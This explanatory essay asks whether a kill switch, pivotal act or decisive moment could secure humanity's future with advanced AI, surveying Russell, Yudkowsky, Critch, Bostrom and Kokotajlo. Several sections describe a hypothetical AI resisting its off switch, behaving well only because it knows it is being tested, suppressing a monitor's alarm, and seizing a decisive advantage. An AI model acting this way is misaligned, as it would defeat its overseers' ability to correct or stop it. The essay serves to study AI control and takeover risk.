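# Is there a single switch or decisive moment that could secure humanity's future with AI?

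## What a master switch or decisive moment would have to be

Some people who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) believe that humanity's future with it depends on one thing, such as a switch that stops a dangerous system or a short period in which governments can still act. Others doubt that any such thing exists, or that anyone could recognise it. The question is about as old as the electronic computer. On 15 May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk on the BBC's Third Programme called "Can Digital Computers Think?". No recording survives, but a transcript and Turing's script do (Jones, 2004, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*). In the talk, Turing supposed that a machine might come to think more intelligently than people (reprinted in Gonçalves, 2023, *Irony with a Point*). Even if people could keep such machines subservient, he said, "for instance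 by turning off the power at strategic moments", humans as a species would still feel "greatly humbled".

Turing mentioned cutting the power as a concession, without arguing that it would work, and his concern in that passage was the humiliation. In another radio talk of about the same year, he expected the machines "to take control" at some stage. He also thought the danger was fairly distant and would arrive within the next thousand years, if at all. But his half-sentence has two parts that are easy to confuse: the power supply, which people could cut, and the "strategic moments", which somebody would have to recognise.

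The best-known answer to him comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article from October 2019, Russell argues that a machine cleverer than its operators will already have thought of the off switch and taken steps against it. It would do this even without a wish to live, because it will fail at its objective if someone turns it off. Russell compares the operators to a person who hopes to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go-playing program, "just by putting stones on the right squares". The rules of Go allow the winning moves, but the human player has no way to know which they are while the program answers every move.

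### Superintelligence, misalignment and takeover

A superintelligence is an AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at almost every cognitive task, including strategy. Some definitions add further abilities. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, adds the ability to act in the physical world, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* adds self-improvement. These additions matter because a program that only answers questions is presumably easier to switch off than one that runs factories or designs its own successors. Nielsen also points out that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, since it would remain subject to physics, economics and the limits of computation. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, rejects the concept, arguing that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably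 have better short-term memory than people, but their survival still depends on humans allowing it. No superintelligence exists yet. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in 2026 that it "is arriving", while other people think it is many decades away.

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend, even if nobody builds in malice. In Russell's account, engineers give a machine a fixed objective, they cannot write down everything that people care about, and the machine pursues what they wrote. His everyday example is a social-media algorithm that was given the objective of getting clicks and learned to get them by manipulating users' preferences. He also argues that a capable system would derive much the same intermediate aims from any objective, including staying switched on and acquiring resources, since both are useful for nearly everything. Yann LeCun,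 formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disputes that step, saying that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one. Russell replies that a subgoal has the same effect as an instinct. He was writing before today's language models, which get much of their behaviour from examples and human feedback, and people disagree about how well his picture of one fixed objective fits them.

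Misalignment concerns a system's goals and is separate from being out of control. A system with the wrong goals may sit harmlessly on a server that its operators can turn off. Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, uses the looser word "rogue" for AI that acts outside human control or pursues goals humans did not intend.

AI takeover means that AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes. In Nielsen's version, systems with their own agendas take on more and more control until they use the Earth for their own ends, and people cannot easily reclaim the power they have ceded. Informed people disagree enormously about how likely this is. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence with current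 methods, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median view he sums up as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". The same report includes the opposing view of LeCun, who considers fears of an unstoppable takeover overblown and thinks centralised human control of AI is the bigger danger. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the odds that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death at about 50%.

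Nielsen thinks the argument over takeover is partly a distraction. He worries that a superintelligence would make it much easier to discover and build weapons of mass killing, whether humans or machines controlled it. If he is right, even a perfect defence against takeover would not guarantee that things go well.

### The lever and the threshold

A lever here is an action or mechanism that people could use to change the outcome. A threshold is a level of capability, or a moment, after which the outcome or people's power over it changes sharply. The single-lever view covers two claims. The first is that one lever would decide whether the outcome is good, and the second is that one threshold marks the last time at which a lever works. People often make both claims together, but either could be true without the other.

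A proposal for a switch doesn't have to involve a decisive moment. Members of both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the United States Congress in the summer of 2026. It would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products, according to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* The switch is meant to work as well next year as it does today, and a legislator could vote for it without thinking that it settles anything about humanity's long-term future.

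Wang's warning, by contrast, is about timing and names no single lever. He wrote that how humanity acts "over the next year" will have great consequences for the world that follows. He proposed that the whole industry depart from its default path, which would take many changes by many companies. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, combines a single lever with a claim about timing. He argues that governments should ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another "warning shot", meaning an incident bad enough to alarm people but small enough to survive.

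In September 2026 a group of researchers proposed a threshold defined by what AI can do. They warned that the "window for action may close" once AI begins to improve itself (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). They fear an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic back the warning and urge governments to act, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

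A threshold of this kind is a level of capability rather than a date. When Hinton says that Congress has "maybe a year" left, he is estimating when the world will reach that level, and he could be right about the level but wrong about the year. People might also cross the threshold without noticing. Losing the power to influence an outcome does not by itself make the outcome bad, so anyone who argues from "we will soon be unable to act" to "we will soon be doomed" also has to show that things go badly when nobody can intervene. Russell's account of misalignment is one attempt to show this.

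### The candidates, before and after

Five proposals come closest to what a single decisive lever would be.

- A kill switch is a technical or legal means of stopping a running AI system quickly, on the model of the one big switch that shuts off every machine in a factory.
- A pivotal act, a term of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is one action, usually done with a powerful AI, that makes a large positive difference a billion years later.
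- Winning the race means that one country or company builds the most powerful AI first and uses its lead to shape what everyone else can do.
- A halt enforced through chips stops anyone from building a superintelligence by controlling the specialised processors that the work requires.
- Acting before an intelligence explosion means putting rules and safeguards in place while people still do most of the work of AI research.

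Supporters of a race for AI dominance or a halt to development do not always claim that either would secure humanity's future. The White House said in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, but a country can pursue dominance without believing that winning would do that. The plan also contains 103 recommendations, according to Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a postponement, possibly of decades, until people have developed and put in place proper protections, so what people do during the halt would still matter.

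The objections to a lever depend largely on whether people would use it before or after a superintelligence exists. A halt and early action against an intelligence explosion both come before. The opponents at that stage are other people: companies that want to carry on, governments that suspect each other of cheating, and buyers who want chips they are not allowed to have. Regulators have faced similar opponents in other fields. The difficulties are reaching agreement, enforcing it, and getting everyone to pay for preventing something nobody has yet seen.

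Engineers would install a kill switch for a superintelligence in advance, but somebody would have to use it while the system is running, so Russell's objection applies in full. Today's weaker systems are a different case. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that making a local cutoff is probably "technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, while stopping AI across the whole world would be almost impossible. Russell's argument about superintelligence is therefore no reason to doubt that a switch works on one company's servers in 2026, but a switch that works there is little evidence that one would work on a superintelligence.

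The other two candidates, the race and the pivotal act, are harder to classify. The race is to build a superintelligence, so it takes place before anyone has one, but the winner gets lasting control only if the system does what the winner wants. A pivotal act needs an AI that can do something people cannot do themselves and that will still do it on request. Whether such an AI counts as a superintelligence depends on the act.

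### Four tests

For any of these candidates to decide the outcome by itself, four things would have to be true of it:

1. The lever exists.
2. People can identify it in time.
3. It works against an opponent that adapts.
4. Its effect lasts.

A master switch would have to exist. Scribner notes that AI has no red button, and that strong systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. Engineers might change this. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. Even then, there may be no usable switch for reasons other than engineering. Nielsen asks whether society could "turn off" Facebook or X if they turned out to do more harm than good. Their servers can be switched off, but he thinks it would not be easy in practice because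 so many people and powerful interests depend on the platforms.

Identifying the lever in time means knowing both which one to use and when to use it. Nitzberg observes that the people in charge of a kill switch may have to decide before they have all the information. Irving (2026) makes a broader claim in its title, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*. Experts can also be wrong. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Some levers also take a long time to prepare. Russell imagines an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069 and asks whether anyone would wait until 2068 to start work. Nobody can say in advance how long a defence will take to build, so the last useful moment to begin may come decades before the danger does.

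Past success is weaker evidence that a control will work when the opponent can adapt. A shutdown procedure that has worked a hundred times on programs that did not resist may still fail on one that does. As Scribner puts it, researchers do not yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them. Human opponents pose the same problem, though less severely. A company that cannot buy chips in one country may look for them in another or learn to manage with fewer.

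Shutting down one dangerous system may not have a lasting effect, because people would still know how to build another. Nielsen makes a similar argument about alignment. If a company builds a superintelligence that does only what it should, other groups will still build their own, with other aims, unless that company comes to dominate everyone else. Those groups will not have to use the methods that made the first system safe. Safeguards on an existing model can also be removed cheaply. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to create a pandemic.

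A lever can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose an office corridor has a steel door that, once shut, holds back a fire for an hour. The door works, but the building has no smoke detectors, so it could still burn down because nobody knows when to close the door. If the staff shut it every time they smell smoke, the cause will usually be something harmless like burnt toast, and before long somebody will wedge the door open for convenience. If they wait until they see flames, the fire may already be on both sides.

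Smoke detectors would solve that problem for an accidental fire. But an arsonist can study the door and jam its hinges, start a second fire on the far side, or set off false alarms for a month until the staff ignore them. Even with good detectors and no arsonist, the door holds for only an hour. If the fire brigade does not come by then, the fire gets through, and a door that passed the other three tests has only delayed the loss.

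A fire door that fails one time in ten is still well worth having in a building that also has sprinklers, alarms and staircases. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, thinks of AI kill switches in much the same way, as "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. One of several measures can fail a test while the others still do some good, but a measure that is supposed to decide the outcome alone has to pass all four tests.

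## The theoretical case for one decisive act or moment

Some theorists think that humanity needs one decisive safeguard against advanced AI and cannot rely on several imperfect ones, because one rival project or one failed experiment could undo everything people had got right elsewhere. Of the four best-known arguments for this view, two come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and one from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. All four predate ChatGPT. They concern AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can), which nobody had built when they were written, so they depend heavily on their premises.

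### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

Yudkowsky's argument begins with the problem that Nielsen raised about rival builders. In steps, it runs:

1. A powerful, misaligned AGI would kill everyone.
2. Soon after one group can build a powerful AGI, several others will be able to.
3. Aligning the first group's AGI, which means getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend, does not align anybody else's.
4. So if humanity is to survive, somebody has to use the first aligned AGI to stop the others. That use is the pivotal act.

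In the transcript of a September 2021 discussion with Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI researcher, Yudkowsky guesses that in the best case there would be three months to two years in which only a few groups had AGI. In MIRI's *agi ruin*, an edition of an essay he first published in 2022, he expects five more groups to be able to destroy the world two years after the leader can. He does not show how he derived either figure.

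His usual example is to build self-replicating, molecular-scale machines and release them into the open air to melt every GPU in the world, since developers train AI on these processors. He does not propose doing this and uses the example to show roughly how much power the act would take. The machines would have to cope with the unpredictable conditions of the outside world, which would make the AI that built them needlessly hard to align. He told Ngo that he had an easier act in mind but did not name it because it was also outside the range of what politicians can discuss.

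The required power is also why he thinks no "weak" pivotal act exists. If people could stop every other AGI project without a very capable AI, they could do it today, and an AI too weak to be dangerous would add little to what they can already do. He says that a sponge is safe, but building one doesn't stop the next company from destroying the world six months later.

Yudkowsky meant the term to be narrow. In his entry on it, now on the discussion forum LessWrong, he calls it a "guarded" term because he expects people to stretch it. For example, someone who wants a grant for a paper on unemployed truck drivers might argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI. He wanted a definition that would exclude such a paper. He compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, the red ones good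 and the black ones fatal. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but would not count.

"Pivotal" originally covered catastrophes as well as good events, so researchers had no precise term for actions that secure a good future for humanity. The usage changed in 2021, and by late that year they were using "pivotal act" only for good events that secure such a future or drastically raise its chances.

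Under the second half of that definition, a pivotal act need not secure humanity's future by itself. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. In one calendar day, each would have about 27 years to work on alignment. Yudkowsky counts this as pivotal even though they might still fail.

The post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* objects that people now often use "pivotal act" for anything that delays AGI by some years or decades. A defender of the concept replied there that a delay qualifies only together with a plan for using the time. For example, a six-year delay is enough if a second plan would save everyone provided humanity survived for six years after AGI.

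Ngo doubted that the first AGI would have to do anything so drastic. He proposed faster-than-human progress on alignment as a different pivotal act. AIs trained only to make predictions or prove theorems might become far more intelligent than humans without acquiring goals about the outside world. If there is a wide gap between human intelligence and the level at which an AI would try to take over, people could use AIs in that gap to solve alignment.

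Yudkowsky replied that having an AI solve alignment would be more dangerous than nanotechnology, since the AI would have to think about AI code and, in great detail, about human psychology. He also doubted that a system could have the safe abilities without the unsafe ones, just as nobody can train a system to be very good at driving red cars without giving it the basic ability to drive blue ones. He granted Ngo that if a machine-checkable proof of one hard theorem would save the world, a shallow system that had memorised a vast number of proof patterns might find it. But he didn't think alignment research was like that.

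Neither could settle the matter in 2021, when GPT-3 was the main language model available to argue about. If Ngo is right about the gap, the case for something like melting GPUs is much weaker. But his objection doesn't refute the premise about the other groups, because a solution to alignment protects people only if every AI developer uses it.

A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* argues that the concept does harm even when people use it correctly. The commenter calls it a "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that turns out to be harder. Reducing the risk from AI is complicated and ambiguous. A story about nanobots destroying GPUs is simpler to think up, but carrying it out may be harder than solving the original problem. The commenter challenges readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years, and draws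 a comparison with nuclear power stations. Commandos could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down safely, but most of a power station's safety comes from interventions at many points in the chain of causes, with layers of defence that keep one failure from spreading.

A defender answered that AGI is new, so the absence of past pivotal acts is weak evidence. The defender wrote that a rule such as "heroism never makes a big difference in real life" is too general to help people notice an exception. The defender also thought that a concrete plan looks harder mainly because people can see its difficulties, while a vague one lets them feel hopeful for no good reason. Another participant, unsure about the concept as a whole, added that many vaguely helpful plans together may never get humanity out of the dangerous period.

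I find the critic's rejoinder hard to dismiss. The critic claimed only that most safety comes from sources other than a pivotal act. For instance, developers may find that aligned systems perform better, and so have a growing incentive to build them, without any event that looks important at the time. The critic did not say this incentive would be strong enough. But to show that humanity needs a pivotal act, its defenders have to rule out such gradual routes, and they gave little argument for their judgement that these routes would fall short.

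### Critch's pivotal process

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that unsafe projects would follow a safe one. But in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he argues that a company with a safe AGI doesn't have to use it to shut down everyone else. Well before AGI, the company will probably have other capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology. Critch would write that the world "allows" other projects to continue, rather than the leading group, as the usual argument supposes.

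He also thinks that planning a pivotal act does damage long before anyone carries it out. An organisation that intends to destroy other people's hardware has to hire staff who accept that, and they will find it hard to trust outsiders or, as the team grows, each other. Competitors who hear of the plan, perhaps from someone who has left, will fear for their property and safety and race to build powerful AI first. If the organisation ever has a powerful system, its members will feel pressure to use it before a rival can stop them.

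Critch does not object to emergency shutdowns as such. He wants humanity to develop ways of disabling hardware that runs an out-of-control AI, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but he does not want AGI developers to plan this. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022) proposes an alternative, the pivotal process, which reaches the same large change of course through many acts by many people and institutions. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it, and then the world would not have to change all at once.

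Yudkowsky replied scathingly, asking Critch to describe the world dictatorship that would run the emitters, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use on countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vaguer. Another participant added that software able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be complex and constantly updated, which would make it hackable, so the AI could suppress the alarm.

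These are fair points about the immune system, and Critch had said that it needed many more details. But they don't address his claim that planning to attack competitors makes them more dangerous. The main disagreement seems to be about institutions. One commenter on the earlier post said that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that people who favour pivotal acts are mostly just more pessimistic about persuading a body like the United Nations to care.

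MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has since moved some way in Critch's direction. *The Problem*, its 2025 statement, asks governments to create an "off switch" for advanced AI development and to halt progress towards superintelligence until people can align it. Nobody can safely order a superintelligence to perform a pivotal act without being able to align it. A halt that many governments agree to and enforce is at least as drastic as what Yudkowsky had in mind, but it is a process in Critch's terms.

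### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

To carry out a pivotal act, a group needs to be far enough ahead that nobody can prevent it. Bostrom examined how that might happen in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His term for such a lead is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. A 2020 summary of *Superintelligence* on the blog Productivity Readers gives the outline: a machine that reaches strong superintelligence months before any other may have time to deal with all potential rivals and form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single power at the top of the world. As an argument:

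1. An AI that improves fast enough can turn a lead of months into an enormous lead in capability.
2. Whoever is that far ahead can stop everyone else from catching up.
3. If nobody can catch up, the leader's dominance can last indefinitely.
4. So the aims of whoever gets there first may settle the future.

Soon after the book came out, a reading group discussed the chapter in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One estimate was that a project with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this was too high, since a project might dominate by controlling a small but well-chosen part of the economy, such as all the armies of the northern hemisphere, or by stealing faster than the world economy grows. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought it was, if anything, too low. A 10,000-fold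 gain would bring the project to ten trillion dollars, still a modest fraction of world output, and a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought a government was more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to rob the world without serious consequences.

Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress would probably give the leader a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised people. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to think AI was exceptional. Much of the argument therefore depends on the speed of takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence) and on whether there is an intelligence explosion, which a later section covers.

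In a slow takeoff, rivals have time to copy, buy or reinvent what the leader has. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) compares this to the Industrial Revolution, when new technology spread gradually through many economies, and concludes that other states could probably keep up militarily. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) allows that superintelligence might come slowly enough for societies to adapt. Grace had also noticed that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which is therefore probably improving at a similar pace.

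Kokotajlo (2019) made the main attempt to rescue the argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, arguing by analogy with historical cases that a leader could dominate even without a sudden jump. He later added a note saying he had found "a big mistake" in the original argument. The mistake doesn't prove the conclusion false, but anyone who relies on a slow takeoff leading to dominance needs a better argument.

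The historical examples are ambiguous. Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards, and members of Grace's group cited them as proof that a small force with better technology can do this. Others pointed out that the Spaniards brought diseases, took leaders hostage and had help from large numbers of local rebels. Kokotajlo replied years later that an AGI would have human allies too, and might advise one side in a war from behind the scenes.

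One participant in the group also suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities while it alone had atomic bombs. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing vast territories and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. The United States never tried. A government that faces even odds of ruling the world and of being destroyed will usually decline the gamble, but an AI might accept it.

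Any state seeking dominance must now contend with nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* holds that a leading state has a decisive advantage only if it can undermine a rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries but nuclear deterrence still holds, from a "strategic monopoly", in which deterrence fails. To gain that monopoly, a state might use AI to find every nuclear submarine and mobile launcher its adversaries have. Even a successful first strike might not be enough, because domination may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones, as the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes.

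Nobody has said precisely which capability would give its holder a decisive advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), whose authors oppose seeking such an advantage, lists this as an open question, along with whether persuasion alone could be enough. Which capability it is matters because building one specific capability may be much safer than building a superintelligence and then working out what to do with it.

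*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) grants that a state with a decisive advantage in AI could stop all other AI programs by force. But it doubts that the state would remain stable even then, because whoever controlled the AI system could use it to overthrow the government. In MIRI's view, if people built a superintelligence with current methods, the AI itself would gain the decisive advantage, over its makers as well as everyone else.

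### The first critical try

Engineers usually make things safe by watching them fail. Yudkowsky argues in the essay hosted by MIRI that this method breaks down for AGI:

1. Once an AI is capable enough to kill everyone, running it while it is misaligned does kill everyone.
2. Researchers can therefore experiment safely only on weaker systems.
3. Some alignment problems appear only in the more capable ones.
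4. So the methods have to work on the first critical try, against problems nobody has yet seen, because a failure leaves nobody to learn from it.

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle. If people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The solutions in it might be very simple, but simple solutions can take a long time to find. For most of the first decades of neural networks, researchers used a complicated function called a sigmoid. A much simpler function, which returns a number unchanged if it is positive and zero otherwise, turned out to work far better. Finding this out took decades of trial and error, and he expects researchers to have neither the time nor the repeated attempts with AGI. He also doesn't require perfect alignment, and would accept a useful AGI with a less than 50%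 chance of killing more than a billion people.

The possibility of deception is a reason to believe the third premise. A sufficiently capable AI might behave well because it has worked out that its operators are testing it. MIRI compares such tests to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power. Researchers need to know how the AI behaves when it really could take over, and they can see that only by giving it the chance.

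A pivotal act would itself be a first critical try. Yudkowsky notes that you don't get a thousand failed attempts at burning all the GPUs "because people will notice".

The argument treats danger as a threshold that an AI is either below or above. The critic who complained of a wrong-way reduction thinks Yudkowsky and his colleagues do this habitually, dividing systems into strong ones, which can perform pivotal acts, and weak ones, which cannot, and then sorting safety tools by whether they work on the strong ones. If capability instead rises in small steps, each system will resemble the one before it, and a method that worked on the last has a reasonable chance of working on the next. Some failures along the way would be terrible but not final, since people could try again even after an AI killed a million of them.

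Yudkowsky allows that researchers could provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory. For that to work, they would have to foresee all the dangerous problems and reproduce them in a weak system, and their solutions would have to carry over to a strong system. He says this "sounds possibly kinda hard".

Gradual progress doesn't entirely remove the difficulty. Some system will still be the first that could overpower everyone, and nobody will have seen how such a system behaves when it has that option. But that first time decides everything only if a failure would be total and earlier systems have taught people too little to prevent it. Yudkowsky's confidence that both conditions hold rests partly on Vingean uncertainty, the claim that people cannot foresee what a superior intelligence will do, which the next section discusses.

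### Kokotajlo's point of no return

People who ask how long humanity has left usually want to know when AI could take over. According to Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, that is the wrong date to plan by. His first premise is that a deadline matters because of what people can still do before it. His second is that those trying to reduce the risk may lose most of their influence long before any AI is in control. It follows that the date to plan by, which he calls the point of no return, may come years before the takeover. He gives three examples:

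- A superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other groups are about to build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. The conquest might take years, but nobody can prevent it any longer.
- Many weaker AIs are spreading through the economy and improving much faster than the methods for making them safe. They earn so much money that politicians cannot slow them down.
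- AI is not very capable except at persuasion. Propaganda has made everything so tribal that no government or AI company will take the risk seriously, or else the people who worried about it have themselves lost the ability to think clearly.

In the last case, a fairly weak AI is enough. For someone choosing a career, the argument counts against plans that take many years to pay off. Kokotajlo adds that influence might fade over several years rather than vanish in a day, and that the fading may already have begun. This is close to the theories of gradual disempowerment discussed in a later section.

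A reader of the post objected that a point of no return is not a fact about the world, because it depends on what people have available to intervene and how quickly they can use it. A ball dropped from 44 metres, for example, gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second and lands after about three seconds. A net that can hold the ball at up to 9.8 metres per second is useful only during the first second. A net that holds at twice that speed is useful until the end of the next second, and one that can take 30 metres per second works all the way to the ground. If the catcher needs a second and a half to fetch the medium net, they have to start within half a second of the drop.

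The point of no return depends on the means of intervening, so nobody can find that point first and then decide how strong those means should be. The same applies to AI. A campaigner who needs ten years to build a political movement may already be too late when a government that could close every large data centre in a week still has time. The government's deadline would also move later if it spent this year preparing to close them in a day. MIRI's proposed off switch would be a stronger means of intervening in this sense.

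Kokotajlo replied that he had always meant the point to be relative to a "we" with a certain amount of influence, and the post does define it by what "we AI risk reducers" can do. The reader still objected that real influence is so complicated that there will probably be no single event anyone could identify as the moment it all went wrong. In the reader's view, people lost a little influence when OpenAI was founded, and a little in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment. Kokotajlo answered that he measures the loss from today's level, so the point of no return comes when most of the influence people still have is gone.

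That answer is consistent, but it makes the point a threshold somebody chooses during a gradual decline in influence, rather than a sudden drop. Influence may not fall steadily either. Another reader observed that people today are trying to shape something they barely understand, and that in some years they may know enough to do more. I think the practical advice still holds because slow plans need an early start, but these objections rule out a single date that is the same for everybody.

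### Which tests the arguments meet

If the premises of each argument are true, Bostrom's argument comes closest to describing a master switch. Under its premises, the advantage exists, works against human rivals who adapt, and lasts because the holder can keep others from catching up. But it does not clearly pass the test of identification, because the leader may not be able to tell in time whether the lead is large enough. It also works against an adapting AI only if the leader's own AI is aligned, which is a separate premise.

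The pivotal act is a weaker candidate. Yudkowsky's premises imply that humanity needs such an act, but not that one exists. In the strongest version, the act guarantees a win, so by definition it would hold against rivals and last. But nobody can identify it in time until someone names an act that an aligned AI could perform, and Yudkowsky has deliberately withheld his best candidate. An act that only raises the chance of a win would not necessarily last.

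The argument for a first critical try describes a decisive moment but provides no action that would secure humanity's future. If the premises hold, the moment exists and a failure is permanent, but a success need not be, because other groups can still build a misaligned AI. That risk was the reason for wanting a pivotal act. People may recognise the moment only afterwards, and the argument also gives reason to doubt that any method will work against an opponent that adapts.

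Kokotajlo's point of no return depends on who is acting and what they can do. By definition, the loss of influence at that point is lasting. But all three of his scenarios could unfold with no AI visibly in charge of anything, so people could easily pass the point without noticing. Knowing the date would also not be enough for them to work out what to do before it.

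## The argument that a superior intelligence cannot be predicted

The main argument against a master switch is that people would have to choose one without knowing how a superintelligence would try to get around it. Fiction writers face a similar problem. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, sent the editor John Campbell a story about a mind greater than any human's. Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can call a character a genius but still has to think of the genius's plans.

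### Vinge's principle

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, claims that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers couldn't play nearly that well, so they can't have known its moves in advance. Tic-tac-toe is an exception because it is simple enough for an ordinary adult to play perfectly, so no machine can play it better.

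The claim also covers only people who work "without machine aid". A reader of the entry objects, correctly, that somebody could predict every one of Deep Blue's moves by doing its calculations on paper, but concedes that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. A prediction is no use if it arrives after the move. A fast computer running a copy of the AI would remove the delay, but the copy would act as the original does only if it received the same information, which nobody fully knows in advance.

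### Uncertain moves and a predictable result

A stronger player's moves are harder to predict, but the result of the game is easier to predict. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the modern chess program Stockfish 17 as an example. An ordinary player has little idea what move it will make next but no doubt that it will win. Vingean uncertainty is the term for this situation, in which people cannot predict a smarter agent's actions but are confident that it will reach its goal.

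An onlooker can predict who will win a chess game without being able to predict the moves. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and an onlooker who has no idea which it will choose gives each a 5% chance. If a program that picks moves at random took Deep Blue's place, the onlooker's forecast for the next move would be the same, but the onlooker should bet on Deep Blue to win and on the random program to lose. A strange move by the random program is probably a blunder, but if Deep Blue makes one, the onlooker has probably missed the reason for it.

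Similarly, someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict next week's room temperature without knowing when the heating will come on.

The onlooker is confident that Deep Blue will win for three reasons, all of which are weaker for a superintelligence. First, the onlooker knows that Deep Blue is trying to win, whereas a misaligned AI's goal may be unknown. Russell's argument about intermediate aims partly addresses this, since an AI with almost any goal would have reason to stay switched on. Second, Deep Blue has a record against strong players, which no superintelligence has. Third, the onlooker assumes that Deep Blue can still win from its current position. A kill switch is meant to put an AI in a position it cannot win, so simply assuming that the AI will win means assuming that the switch fails.

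### How many strategies an AI could have

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, uses a broader term, calling an agent "cognitively uncontainable" when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. A novice at chess cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't knock the board over.

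An agent can also be uncontainable without being smarter than people. If it searches among options that humans find hard to think about, it may surprise them even if it is less competent overall. Some of the difficulty could therefore arise well before superintelligence.

The size of the problem depends on how rich the domain is. *Rich domain* gives two conditions for richness: people cannot search through all the best strategies, and the known rules don't let them easily prove that some event is impossible. The entry ranks examples from narrow to rich, in the order of tic-tac-toe as a purely logical game, chess, Go, tic-tac-toe in the real world, the human brain, the internet and the real world as a whole. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above Go because it involves a real opponent. Yudkowsky imagines a program that turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays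 a bystander to punch the other player in the face.

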